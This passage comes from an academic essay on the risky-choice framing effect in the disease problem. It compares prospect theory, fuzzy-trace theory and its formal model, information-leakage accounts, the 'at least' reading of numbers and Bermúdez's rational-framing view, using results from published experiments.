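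So the framing effect should shrink towards the ends of the probability scale. It does, but *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* reports a sizeable effect even there. This counts somewhat against prospect theory, but not decisively, because if choices are noisy, some gap between the frames can remain even when the same option is favoured in both.

There is also evidence that reference points matter when it is clear where they are. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman offered people an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, and asked how large the prize would have to be to make up for raising the possible loss to $50. The median answer was $112, so people wanted $62 more in winnings to make up for $30 more in losses. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every amount in the original gamble, which gave an even chance of winning $50 or $120. When the smaller prize fell by $30, to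 $20, people wanted the larger one to rise by only $29. The compensation they required fell by about half, apparently because they could no longer lose anything.

That is strong evidence for reference dependence, the general claim that people value changes and not only final amounts. But the result depends on loss aversion, which makes no difference in the disease problem, and plus and minus signs set the reference point rather than verbs. To test the explanation of the disease problem directly, researchers would have to measure the reference point separately. For example, they could ask people whether 200 survivors would be better or worse than what they had in mind, and see whether the answer predicts the choice.

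### Negations and missing information

The standard wording is easy to classify as a gain or a loss, but small changes make it much harder. "400 people will not be saved" uses the verb of the gain frame but reports the deaths, as the loss frame does. Readers could classify it as a gain because of the verb or as a loss because of the deaths. Prospect theory cannot settle which is right, because its formulas take numbers as inputs and include no rule for turning a sentence into a number.

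A complete description, which states both how many people are saved and how many die, raises the same difficulty. Prospect theory permits three responses when people are told that 200 will be saved and 400 will die. They might register only the 200 saved and prefer the sure option, or register only the 400 deaths and prefer the gamble. They might also add the two values together, which with the 1992 parameters gives −333 for the sure option and −260 for the gamble, so they would prefer the gamble.

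Defenders can fairly reply that prospect theory was meant to explain how people evaluate options, and that a theory of how they read descriptions of those options can be added. But the added theory would then provide much of the explanation of framing effects. Even if people's stable values were exactly as Tversky and Kahneman describe, we might not be able to predict from those values alone which wordings will change a choice.

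In prospect theory, a result at the reference point has a value of zero. Leaving the branch in which none are saved or none die out of the gamble's description should therefore not change the calculation, and experimenters have tested this prediction by removing that branch. Kühberger cites evidence that people do not treat zero outcomes as having zero value.

It would be surprising if people treated "no one will be saved" as neutral in the disease problem, since it means that 600 people die. If the phrase strikes them as bad, it makes the gamble less attractive in the gain frame, and if "nobody will die" strikes them as good, it makes the gamble more attractive in the loss frame. These two reactions could produce the usual framing effect even if people valued lives in exact proportion to their number and weighted each outcome by its stated probability.

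## Fuzzy-trace theory: choosing by the simplest meaning of the options

Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the framing effect to these two reactions to "none". Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd applied the theory to framing in *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice* (1991), proposing that people prefer to reason with the simple meaning of a problem rather than its exact details.

### Gist and verbatim representations

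A verbatim representation is a precise record of surface information, such as exact words and numbers, while a gist representation keeps only the essential meaning. Someone who reads that 200 people will be saved may store both that sentence and the simpler thought that some people will be saved. The theory holds that people work from these representations even while the text is in front of them, not only when they have to remember it.

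Reyna (2012), in *A new intuitionism*, argues that people form separate memories of a text's exact words and its gist at about the same time. Earlier researchers thought that readers extract the gist from their memory of the exact words and then forget the words. Reyna's evidence comes from experiments in which people who read "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table" often claimed to have also read "The bird is under the table", which follows from the other two sentences but was never shown. If gist came from memory of the exact words, people who remembered the original sentences should also be more likely to accept the new one. In ordinary recognition tests, Reyna and Kiernan found no relation between recognizing the original sentences and accepting new ones. After a week, people who accepted the original sentences did tend to accept the new ones, because they were now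 judging both by their meaning. When people had a strong memory of the exact words, for example after repetition, the relation was negative, because they could use that memory to reject sentences they had not seen.

These results are good evidence that people hold both kinds of representation, but they do not show which kind people use to make choices. The theory addresses choice with a further assumption, called the fuzzy-processing preference, that most adults rely on the simplest gist that lets them do the task.

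### When people need more detail

The theory distinguishes three levels of detail for numbers. The categorical level records only whether there is some of a quantity or none. The ordinal level records which of two quantities is larger. The exact level keeps the numbers themselves, which people can use to roughly work out an option's expected value, or average outcome.

According to Reyna, adults start at the categorical level and move to a finer one only if they cannot tell the options apart. Suppose one medical treatment carries a 20% risk of death and another a 10% risk. Both carry some risk, so they look the same at the categorical level. At the ordinal level, one risk is lower than the other, so the patient can choose without arithmetic.

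The Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953, shows how the move between levels can produce inconsistent choices. People first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most prefer the chance of $5 million. Expected utility theory does not allow this pair of choices, because the second problem only removes the same 89% chance of $1 million from both options.

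In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, Reyna (2018) explains the switch by the gist of each pair of options. The first choice is between getting some money and getting some or none, and this gist favours the certain $1 million. In the second, either option could leave people with nothing, so they have to compare amounts. The chances of 10% and 11% seem about the same, but $5 million is clearly more than $1 million.

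### The disease problem in steps

The same procedure gives the following comparisons for the disease problem:

| Level | Gain frame: sure option against gamble | Favours | Loss frame: sure option against gamble | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical | Some saved, against some saved or none saved | Sure option | Some die, against some die or none die | Gamble |
| Ordinal | Fewer saved with a higher chance, against more saved with a lower chance | Neither | Fewer die with a higher chance, against more die with a lower chance | Neither |
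| Exact | 200 saved, against 1/3 × 600 = 200 saved | Neither | 400 die, against 2/3 × 600 = 400 die | Neither |

In the gain frame, people simplify "200 people will be saved" to "some are saved" and the gamble to "some are saved or none are", dropping the probabilities. Both options then include some people being saved, so the only difference is that the gamble might save nobody. People then retrieve from long-term memory the value that saving some people is better than saving none, which favours the sure option.

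In the loss frame, "400 people will die" becomes "some die", and the gamble becomes "some die or none die". Only the gamble might let everyone live, so the stored value that no one dying is better than some people dying favours it. DeKay's summary of the theory notes that the finer levels rarely matter in framing problems because the options generally have equal expected values.

This derivation works even if people value lives in exact proportion to their number, because the options then tie when people compare the exact numbers. According to Reyna, framing effects get larger when experimenters remove the numbers from the problem. This favours the explanation, because prospect theory's value function needs numbers, whereas a contrast between some and none does not.

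The two stored values are also consistent, since anyone who wants people to live will think both that saving some is better than saving none and that no deaths are better than some deaths. The theory agrees with the constructive view that people form part of their answer on the spot, since they derive the gist while reading, but it holds that they already have the values. On this view, a concern for life is a fairly simple format-bound attitude.

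But these values are so widely shared that they can't explain why people disagree. Presumably almost all of the 28% who chose the gamble in the original gain frame also thought that saving some people was better than saving none. To explain their choice, the theory needs an account of how other considerations compete with the categorical gist.

### From gist to choice probabilities

David Broniatowski and Reyna developed a formal model that does this. In the version they set out in *Process Modeling of Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* (2016), each of the three levels receives a score: −1 if it favours the sure option, +1 if it favours the gamble, and 0 if it favours neither. If all three levels carry the same weight, the probability that a person chooses the gamble is

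P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aS + b))

Here S is the sum of the three scores. The parameter a controls how strongly the scores affect choice, and b is a general tendency to take risks, which is positive for people who like risk. If S and b are both zero, the probability is 50%.

In the disease problem, S is −1 in the gain frame and +1 in the loss frame. Broniatowski and Reyna used earlier studies to estimate a at 0.89 and b at 0.22 for people who see only one frame. With these values, 66% of people should choose the sure option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame. The original figures were 72% and 22%, and the closest replications averaged 63% and 41%.

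The model predicts the direction of the effect, but its size depends on a. With both parameters free, it can match any pair of percentages in which the gamble is more popular in the loss frame. Setting a to 1.1 and b to 0.16 reproduces the original result, and setting them to 0.45 and −0.08 reproduces the average of the replications. A good fit to one version of the problem is therefore weak evidence for the model. A stronger test is whether the same parameters fit other problems, where the three levels have different scores.

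Broniatowski and Reyna ran such a test on 88 pairs of problems. They measured fit by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives a higher probability to the choices people made. A model that treated every choice as a coin toss scored −7,491, and one with separate parameters for every study scored −6,570. A model with one average value of a and one of b for all the studies scored −6,826, which closed about 72% of the gap between those two scores. Letting the parameters vary with factors such as age, nationality and experimental design raised the score to −6,672, or 89% of the gap, and this version did best after a penalty for extra parameters.

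In the fullest report, *A formal model of fuzzy-trace theory* (2018), Broniatowski and Reyna reviewed published work on 16 variations of framing problems and the Allais paradox. The model correctly predicted 82 of 88 comparisons between gain and loss conditions (93%) and 153 of 170 individual conditions (90%). This is a strong record for such a simple model, but most of the results were already known, except those from variations that Reyna and Brainerd had designed to test the theory, such as leaving out part of the gamble. The test therefore mainly shows that one set of rules can account for the results together.

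Some independent evidence suggests that b measures willingness to take risks. In *Formalizing Risky Choice with a Logistic Model of Fuzzy Trace Theory* (2015), Broniatowski and Reyna fitted the model to 26 studies of the disease problem and compared b with a published index of how uncomfortable people in each country are with uncertainty. The correlation was −0.455, so b tended to be lower in countries where people dislike uncertainty more.

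The simple version of the model is harder to reconcile with the fuzzy-processing preference. Consider a choice between $180 for certain and a 90% chance of $250. If people stop at the simplest level that separates the options, they should take the $180, because the gamble might pay nothing. But the model always counts all three levels. The gamble is worth $225 on average, so the exact level favours it and cancels the categorical level. Only b is left, and with the value of 0.25 from Broniatowski and Reyna's example, the model predicts that 56% of people choose the gamble.

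The same problem arises if the gamble in the disease problem offers a one-in-three chance of saving 630 people instead of 600. Reyna expects this to weaken the preference for the sure option, by an amount that depends partly on numeracy. With equal weights, an average advantage of ten lives would cancel the categorical gist as completely as an advantage of a hundred. Broniatowski and Reyna describe equal weights as a simplifying assumption. Giving the categorical level more weight would restore the preference for gist but add another parameter to estimate.

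They also tested an account of how individuals choose, which again gives gist a smaller role than the theory's general statements suggest. In this account, people who are not "numerate" follow the frame, while numerate people choose according to their taste for risk whichever frame they see. With the parameters above, 59% of people count as numerate, so only the other 41% produce the framing effect. When people see both frames, some notice the connection and repeat their first answer. In three experiments where people saw both frames, the account predicted that 23% to 26% would choose the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame. The actual figures were 21% to 29%, and none of the differences from the predictions was statistically significant.

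Broniatowski and Reyna say that the model does better than prospect theory because prospect theory predicts only which option most people will choose. That comparison is unfair, because researchers have added a noise parameter to prospect theory too, which lets it predict the percentage of people who choose each option. Huizenga and colleagues' comparison of formal models favoured a hybrid. In *Models of Risky Choice Across Ages, Frames, and Individuals*, Reyna (2023) called that comparison "a major contribution" and said that fuzzy-trace theory had predicted some of the surprising results behind it, including the growth of framing effects during childhood.

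### Children, intelligence agents and accountants

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that framing effects get stronger as people grow up and gain experience in a field, because it holds that they rely more on gist. If the effects came from confusion, they should instead fade as people learned arithmetic and gained experience of making decisions. An adult who uses numbers at work should realise that saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 to die, even if a child might not.

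In *Fuzzy-Trace Theory and Framing Effects in Children's Risky Decision Making*, Reyna and Ellis (1994) tested this with preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders. *Reyna & Ellis Risk Task*, a guide to the procedure, describes a game with nine gain problems and nine loss problems. In each, children chose between a transparent bag of prizes and a gamble on a spinner. The younger children paid attention to differences in the number of prizes and showed no framing effect, while the older children treated the different amounts as roughly the same and did show one.

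The younger children responded to the number of prizes, so random choice doesn't explain why they showed no framing effect. Reyna describes children of this age as choosing roughly by expected value, as long as they can see the prizes and the spinner. As children get older, losing two toys out of five begins to feel like a loss, even though they still go home with three.

*The combined role of task, child's age and individual differences* describes the literature on framing and age as mixed, and Kühberger's survey found that age had little influence.

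Evidence about experience comes from *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* by Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2013). They gave 30 risky-choice problems, in gain and loss frames, to intelligence agents, college students and college graduates. The agents showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The graduates fell in between, according to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Intelligence Agents May Be Prone to Irrational Decision Making*.

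However, the study included only 36 agents, according to Medical News Today. Intelligence agents also differ from students in more than experience, since they choose that career and agencies select them for it, so the comparison can't establish that experience made the framing effect larger. It is still evidence against the idea that people show the effect because they aren't used to making risky decisions, since the agents make them routinely.

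Accountants are useful for testing whether framing effects come from difficulty with numbers. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, studied 259 certified public accountants and 648 students. Each participant answered one gain problem and one loss problem, one about disease and the other about business. Both groups showed framing effects, and the accountants' effect was not especially smaller on the business problem, where their training might have helped. Participants also took the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check an appealing first answer. Students with higher scores showed larger framing effects. Accountants' scores were not consistently related to the size of the effect, but those with high scores still showed a robust effect.

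This makes it unlikely that poor arithmetic is the main cause, since accountants are about as numerate as any group researchers could recruit. It also fits poorly with Broniatowski and Reyna's account of individual choice, in which numerate people are the ones who ignore the frame. "Numerate" in that account might be better read as a label for people who happen to compare the exact values, whatever their ability.

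A framing effect that grows with age must depend on something people acquire, which counts against explaining it as mere confusion. But they could be acquiring a bad habit rather than a preference for gist. Children also have to learn what speakers imply by choosing one word over another, so a growing effect would fit an explanation based on language too.

### Working memory

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In *Memory reflected in our decisions* (2010), Corbin, McElroy and Black measured it in 86 people and then gave them a framing problem. People with high working memory capacity showed a clear framing effect, and those with low capacity did not. If better memory makes the effect larger, a lack of mental resources is unlikely to be the cause.

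*Working memory capacity and the risky-choice framing effect* (Bogdanov, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered study of 425 North American participants in which the finding did not replicate. The researchers, who included Corbin and McElroy, repeated the original comparison with the disease problem, then combined three tests of working memory and looked at further problems about human lives. Neither analysis showed that the size of the framing effect depended on working memory. The data were 3 to 10 times more likely if there was no such relation than if there was one. This removes a piece of evidence that better thinkers show larger effects, but it does not support the view that the effect comes from a lack of mental capacity.

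The result does little to test fuzzy-trace theory, because only a negative relation would have counted against it. Bogdanov and colleagues list the theory as compatible with either a positive relation or none. Supporters can expect no relation because the categorical gist is easy for everyone to form, or a positive one because relying on gist is an advanced way of thinking.

### Whether the gist can be chosen to fit the result

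A similar worry applies to gist itself, because the theory can explain any choice if researchers decide what the gist of a problem is after seeing what people chose. Reyna allows a good deal of flexibility in what counts as gist. She says people can treat a small amount as nothing, and that a 20% chance of rain is low while a 20% chance of a heart attack is high. These are plausible claims about meaning, but they make it harder to know in advance what the theory predicts.

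The framing effect narrows at extreme probabilities. It should not do so if people count every chance above zero as a possibility, because the categorical gist is then the same at 1% as at 50%. Perhaps people instead treat a 1% chance as no chance. If the gamble has a 1% chance of success, the loss frame then compares "some die" with "some die", which gives no reason to gamble. The gain frame still compares "some saved" with "none saved", which favours the sure option. The effect should therefore narrow without disappearing, as it does. However, this explanation is easy to produce once we know the result.

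The category "some" raises the same difficulty. In the disease problem, the 600 people are everyone at risk, so we could just as naturally describe the gain-frame gamble as saving all or none. Saving some is worse than saving all and better than saving none, so this gist would favour neither option, and the theory would predict no framing effect.

Reyna replies that gist is "not some post hoc speculation", because experiments on how people represent words, pictures and numbers guide her derivations. The formal model also leaves researchers less room to choose the gist. It assigns every amount to either "some" or "none", and if an outcome fits more than one description, it uses the narrowest. Broniatowski and Reyna add in *A Mathematical Formalization of Fuzzy Trace Theory* (2014) that people's knowledge of the topic limits which gists they can form.

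Anyone can use these rules to work out what the model predicts for a new problem, even though the rules don't explain why 600 out of 600 should count as "some" and not "all". Experiments can therefore show the theory to be wrong. If the contrast with "none" produces the effect, the effect should disappear when experimenters delete the branch of the gamble in which none are saved or none die. And if people have lasting gist-based values, their answers to separate questions about those values should predict what they do.

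## The view that the two descriptions do not say the same thing

Prospect theory and fuzzy-trace theory both assume that people take "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" as reports of the same outcome. But people may learn something different from each sentence. If so, they could have a stable attitude to the outcomes and give different answers only because they have different information. Some researchers think listeners draw conclusions from the speaker's choice of words. Others think people interpret the numbers differently than the experimenters intended.

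### Half full and half empty

A four-ounce measuring cup holding two ounces of water is both half full and half empty. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, because if one is true, the other must be. But McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2003 study in which McKenzie and Nelson found that people were more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it had previously been full than if it had been empty. A listener who knows how people talk can therefore infer something about the cup's past that neither description states, which is called information leakage.

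Listeners do make the inference. McKenzie and Nelson found that people were more likely to think a glass had previously been full when told that someone had called it "half empty" rather than "half full", and likewise for "1/4 empty" rather than "3/4 full". People also drew a stronger conclusion from "half empty" than from "half full". This makes sense because speakers usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" is more unusual and more informative.

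In 2006, Sher and McKenzie tested this with real cups. Each participant poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, and then had to place either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Either cup fit the request, but participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely than those asked for a half-full one to pick the cup that had been full. They didn't know the purpose of the experiment, so they probably weren't just giving the answer they thought the experimenters wanted.

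A speaker's words can also reveal an opinion. In an earlier framing study, people gave a research team a larger budget if they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than if they read that 20 had failed. Sher and McKenzie told other participants about a very strong team or a very weak one and asked them to describe its record to a manager. Participants were more likely to mention successes if the team was strong. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

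Leong and colleagues tested in 2017 whether these inferences cause framing effects, which the evidence above does not show. They described a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots", and people valued him more when they read "made". A second group guessed how well a typical player shoots, and their guesses were lower if they had read "made". Each person in a third group read both of the player's figures and a guess from someone in the second group. They valued him more if that guess came from someone who had read "made", so the inference alone was enough to produce the shift. People who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller framing effect for the player, but the usual effect for a medical treatment. They already knew how well players typically shoot, so they had less to infer from the wording.

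This is strong evidence about attribute framing. If information leakage explained every framing effect, the effects would not be evidence against stable attitudes, or even evidence that attitudes are tied to a particular format. The manager wants to fund good teams in both cases and changes only a belief about this team. Similarly, someone who takes an umbrella after hearing a new forecast has not changed their attitude to rain.

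Experimenters assign the wording at random, so in the laboratory it carries no information. Participants may not realise this, or they may respond from habit, which many also defend. McKenzie and colleagues told people about a doctor who could say either that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick, and used a pie chart to show that both statements describe the same result. Just over half still thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words.

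### Why the disease problem is harder to explain this way

McKenzie and colleagues object that both programmes in the disease problem get the same kind of wording. To explain the effect by information leakage, researchers would still have to show that speakers talk about lives saved under certain conditions, and that those conditions make the sure option the better choice.

Kühberger suggests that saying 200 people are saved implies that this is more than expected, so the option must be good. But the same implication should then make the gamble look good too. One possible answer comes from a 2013 study in which Kühberger and Gradl had people evaluate each option separately. The wording affected ratings of the sure option but had little effect on ratings of the gamble. The description of the gamble mentions a good result and a bad one in either frame, so its wording may do less to imply that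 the option is good. This would explain why listeners respond mainly to the wording of the sure option, but we would still need to know whether speakers choose their words in a way that justifies the response.

People also have less to infer here than in the basketball example. They already know from the problem that the disease is expected to kill 600 people, which gives them an obvious comparison for 200 survivors.

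This explanation and prospect theory both use the term "reference point", but *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* stresses that the reference point a speaker communicates is unrelated to the one in prospect theory. In the basketball example, the speaker's reference point is a fact about typical players, and learning it gives people a reason to think better or worse of the player being described. In prospect theory, the reference point can move even if people learn nothing new.

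A framing effect does not require any inference about a speaker, since animals can show a similar effect. Kühberger describes an experiment in which Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one or seven pellets of food after pecking a key. The birds then chose between an option that always gave four pellets and one that gave two or six with equal probability. Four pellets is a gain for a bird that expects one and a loss for a bird that expects seven, and the starlings showed a framing effect comparable to that in humans. The experiment doesn't prove that expectations explain the disease problem.

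### "At least 200 people will be saved"

David Mandel proposed a simpler explanation in 2014. In everyday speech, a number often means "at least" that number. If you ask a shop whether it has four chairs in stock, the assistant can truthfully say yes when there are ten. Mandel argues that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will die.

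This lower-bound reading changes the sure option but not the gamble. In the gamble, either everyone is saved or no one is, and the probabilities of these two outcomes add up to one, so the gamble still saves 200 people on average.

| How people read the sure option | Survivors under the sure option | Average survivors under the gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number, either frame | 200 | 200 | Neither |
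| At least 200 saved | 200 to 600 | 200 | Sure option |
| At least 400 die | 0 to 200 | 200 | Gamble |

If every number in each range were equally likely, the sure option would save 400 people on average in the gain frame and 100 in the loss frame. Much smaller differences would be enough, because someone who values every life equally would be indifferent between the programmes on the exact reading. A difference of even one expected survivor would then determine which programme they chose.

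If this were the whole explanation, people would be choosing the programme with more expected survivors in both frames. They would be consistently applying one attitude, that more survivors are better, to two different sets of outcomes. The 1981 result would then not be a framing effect in the strict sense, which requires the outcomes to be the same in both frames.

Geurts has a different argument against equivalence. Putting "It's good that" in front of each description produces two sentences with clearly different meanings, so he concludes that the descriptions themselves differ in meaning. McKenzie and colleagues reply that it is unclear why a difference in meaning should matter for rational choice unless the descriptions also convey different information. Geurts's example shows that praising an outcome can sound acceptable under one description and monstrous under the other, but it doesn't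 explain why the description would change which programme people prefer.

### Testing the reading with "exactly"

If the lower-bound reading produces the effect, it should disappear when the sure option says that "exactly 200 people will be saved" or "exactly 400 people will die". Mandel tried this with about 38 people in each condition. Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, give the results from the experiment closest to the original:

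| Wording of the sure option | Chose it in the gain frame | Chose it in the loss frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| With "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |

The gap halved, but with so few people this could easily be chance (p = 0.293). The standard error of the 16-point gap is about 11 points, so the results are compatible with no framing effect and with one as large as under the original wording. The word "exactly" should make the sure option less attractive in the gain frame, because it rules out extra survivors, and more attractive in the loss frame, because it rules out extra deaths. The share of people choosing the sure option rose in the loss frame, as expected, but did not fall in the gain frame.

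Simmons and Nelson repeated the procedure with about 98 people in each condition and found a strong framing effect with "exactly" in the text (p < 0.001). They also failed to replicate Mandel's result on the measure he had emphasised, which asked how strongly people preferred one option. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version of the problem. Among the 250 students from the two most recent years, 63% chose the sure option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame. This 38-point gap is larger than the one Mandel found with the original wording.

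Mandel got better evidence from another experiment, in which he asked people how they had understood the numbers. Most took the number in the sure option to mean "at least". The framing effect appeared among these people but not among those who took it as exact. The lower-bound account predicts this result, which doesn't depend on whether one added word changes how people read the sentence. But the people who read the number as exact may differ from the rest in other ways. They were also a minority, and an effect is easy to miss in a small group.

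Chick, Reyna and Corbin addressed this in *Framing effects are robust to linguistic disambiguation* (2016) by teaching students and middle-aged adults to read the numbers as exact. They used instructions and detailed examples to explain that if 200 of the 600 people are saved, the other 400 die, then quizzed participants to check that they had understood. Those who understood still showed robust framing effects.

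This is a better test than adding "exactly", because it checks that people have the intended reading. It also doesn't rely on people who happen to read the numbers as exact without help. Mandel could reply that someone can pass a quiz about what the numbers imply and still return to the everyday reading when choosing. That is possible, but it would be hard to distinguish from fuzzy-trace theory's claim that people know the exact numbers and choose by something vaguer. It also would not explain the strong effects found when the text includes "exactly".

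Mandel can still maintain that the lower-bound reading makes the effect larger for some people, because Chick, Reyna and Corbin argue only that the effect can occur without it. Other evidence supports their argument. Framing effects also occur with money, and McKenzie and colleagues think it implausible that people read a sure gain or loss of money as a minimum. DeKay finds some framing effect even with complete descriptions.

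Adding "exactly" does not make the two descriptions equivalent unless we also assume that everyone not saved will die. As the philosopher Sarah Fisher (2017) points out, people could survive the disease without being saved by either programme. More than 200 people could then survive under the sure option in the gain frame, whereas "400 people will die" suggests that only 200 will. But this difference does not by itself make the sure option better than the gamble. Suppose that a tenth of the people whom the programmes fail to save survive anyway. The sure option then leaves 240 survivors (200 plus a tenth of 400). The gamble has a one-third chance of 600 survivors and a two-thirds chance of 60, which also averages 240. Fisher also notes that framing effects occur where there is no such difference, as with the chances of surviving or dying during an operation.

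The lower-bound reading also causes some trouble for fuzzy-trace theory. In that theory, saving all 600 people counts as "some are saved", which only works if "some" means "some and possibly all". Philosophical critics argue that this commits the theory to a mild version of the lower-bound reading, because "some are saved" then leaves open that the sure option saves everyone. Defenders can answer that people also remember the exact number, which has always been part of the theory. But then they cannot say that people see the two frames as equivalent at the level of gist, which is supposed to determine the choice.

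### Macbeth's two descriptions of one act

José Luis Bermúdez thinks that some framing effects are rational even if people know that both descriptions refer to the same thing and learn nothing new from either. His example in *Rational framing effects* (2022) is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who owes loyalty to his king but wants the crown. Macbeth prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, but he prefers bravely taking the throne to doing his duty, even though he knows that murdering the king and bravely taking the throne are the same act.

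On the standard theory of preference, Macbeth's preferences are incoherent, because the same act can't be both better and worse than doing his duty. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be correct. Each description draws attention to features of the act that give Macbeth real reasons for or against it. If he thought of it only as murder or only as bravery, he would overlook some of those reasons. In Bermúdez's other examples, people can control themselves better by consciously redescribing a temptation or a long-term goal, and two opposing sides may have to see an action in each other's terms before they can settle their conflict.

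Kühberger is not persuaded that this extends to equivalent numerical descriptions. He discusses another of Bermúdez's examples, in which Agamemnon can think of killing his daughter Iphigenia either as murder or as following the will of the goddess Artemis. These descriptions give him different reasons. But Kühberger thinks it is much harder to defend a preference that changes when a project's 70% chance of success is described as a 30% chance of failure.

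The objection seems right about success rates, but Bermúdez can accept most of it. He treats the disease problem as a simple case of priming, in which talk of gains makes people avoid risk and talk of losses makes them seek it. His defence of Macbeth therefore does not extend to the typical respondent to the disease problem.

Someone could still try to extend this view. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that it is reasonable to want to guarantee that some people survive, and also reasonable to want a chance that everyone does. Different descriptions might draw attention to different goals. They also asked participants who had seen both versions of the disease problem how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. People who had switched gave an average rating of 1.3, and people who had not switched gave 0.1. Arguments for and against answering consistently made almost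 no difference. So the people who switched mostly did not regard it as a mistake once they saw the versions side by side. But they had just given two different answers themselves, so they had a motive to call doing so reasonable.

If Bermúdez's account explained the whole effect, it would undermine the argument that someone with an attitude to an outcome must keep the same attitude when the outcome is redescribed. A thoughtful and fully informed person could knowingly endorse two lasting, format-bound attitudes to one outcome, each tied to a description, and keep both after discovering that the descriptions were equivalent. But Macbeth must still decide whether to kill the king, and having both attitudes does not settle that. McKenzie and colleagues note that there is no settled theory of how to choose rationally when one's values conflict in this way. Most framing experiments also can't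 show whether ordinary people have such attitudes, because each participant sees only one description and never has to reconcile it with the other.

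## What happens when parts of the description are removed or completed

The standard wording of the disease problem describes the gamble more fully than the sure option. In the gain frame, people read that the sure option will save 200 and must infer what happens to the other 400, but they read both possible results of the gamble. The competing explanations make mostly the same predictions for the standard wording, but different ones when experimenters complete the description of the sure option or cut part of the description of the gamble.

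### Deleting half of the gamble

The gamble's description has a nonzero part, which gives a number ("1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved"), and a zero part, which says that none are saved or none die. Either part implies the other if you know that the gamble saves everyone or no one. Reyna and Brainerd (1991) presented evidence that some people simplify the problem by mentally dropping one part. When Reyna and Brainerd deleted parts of the gamble themselves, they got similar effects, and people's choices depended on which part remained.

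| Gamble's description | Gain frame | Loss frame | Prospect theory | Fuzzy-trace theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 1/3 chance 600 saved, 2/3 chance none saved | 1/3 chance none die, 2/3 chance 600 die | Framing effect | Framing effect |
| Zero part removed | 1/3 chance 600 saved | 2/3 chance 600 die | Same effect | No effect |
| Nonzero part removed | 2/3 chance none saved | 1/3 chance none die | Larger effect | Larger effect |

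In prospect theory, the zero part adds nothing to the gamble's value, so removing it makes no difference. Removing the nonzero part reduces the gamble's value to zero. With the 1992 parameters, this widens the gap in value between the options from 12 to 106 in the gain frame and from 86 to 439 in the loss frame.

According to fuzzy-trace theory, removing the zero part removes the contrast between "some" and "none", so people have no reason to prefer either option. Removing the nonzero part leaves them comparing "some" directly with "none", so the framing effect should grow. Therefore, only removing the zero part can distinguish the two theories.

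Kühberger and Tanner tested this in 2010 with 558 people from the United States, Germany and other parts of Europe. Each person saw one frame and one kind of description in four problems about polluted water, genetically engineered crops, a fish disease and an endangered forest. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions* (2021), Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China. The table gives the share of choices that went to the gamble.

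| Gamble's description | 2010, gain frame | 2010, loss frame | 2021, gain frame | 2021, loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Zero part removed | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Nonzero part removed | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

Without the zero part, the framing effect disappeared in both experiments. This clearly supports fuzzy-trace theory, and the theory's formal model also roughly predicts how many people chose the gamble. None of the three levels of detail favors either option when the zero part is missing, so with the parameters that Broniatowski and Reyna estimated from earlier studies, the model predicts that 55% of people will choose the gamble in either frame. The observed figures range from 48% to 57%.

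The theory's explanation of why people become indifferent is less secure. Reyna and colleagues argue that without the contrast with "none", people rely on the exact numbers, which tie because both options save 200 people on average. If so, breaking the tie should change their choices. Zhou and colleagues broke it in a further experiment with 906 people. In the scenario, 32, 40 or 48 children were sick. The sure option protected the health of 10, and the gamble offered a 25% chance of protecting them all, which averages 8, 10 or 12. As the average rose from 8 to 12, the share choosing the gamble when its zero part was left out of the description went from 56% to 60% in the gain frame and from 57% to 58% in the loss frame. The formal model, with the same parameters and equal weights for the three levels, predicts a rise from 34% to 75%.

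Zhou and colleagues count this as support for fuzzy-trace theory, because it suggests that people ignored the exact numbers. But the theory predicts that people will use those numbers here, since the simpler levels no longer favour either option. Reyna and colleagues cite other experiments in which choices did shift with the average outcome. Zhou and colleagues' participants also answered several versions in a row, which may have led them to repeat their answers. Still, if many people had no basis left for choosing and guessed, we would expect shares this close to half that barely change with the stakes. Some answers in this condition could therefore be random in the way Converse described, even though random answers cannot explain the standard framing effect.

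Defenders of prospect theory can also reply that people may guess at the missing outcomes. Someone who reads only "1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved" may suppose that a few people are saved the rest of the time too, and someone who reads only "2/3 probability that 600 people will die" may suppose that a few die otherwise. These guesses make the gamble look better in the gain frame and worse in the loss frame, so they would shrink the framing effect even if people valued outcomes as prospect theory says. Zhou and colleagues accept that the theory does not address undisclosed information, and think it would be unwise to reject it on their results. However, Chick, Reyna and Corbin found the same deletion effects after teaching people to fill in the missing outcomes, so guesses are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

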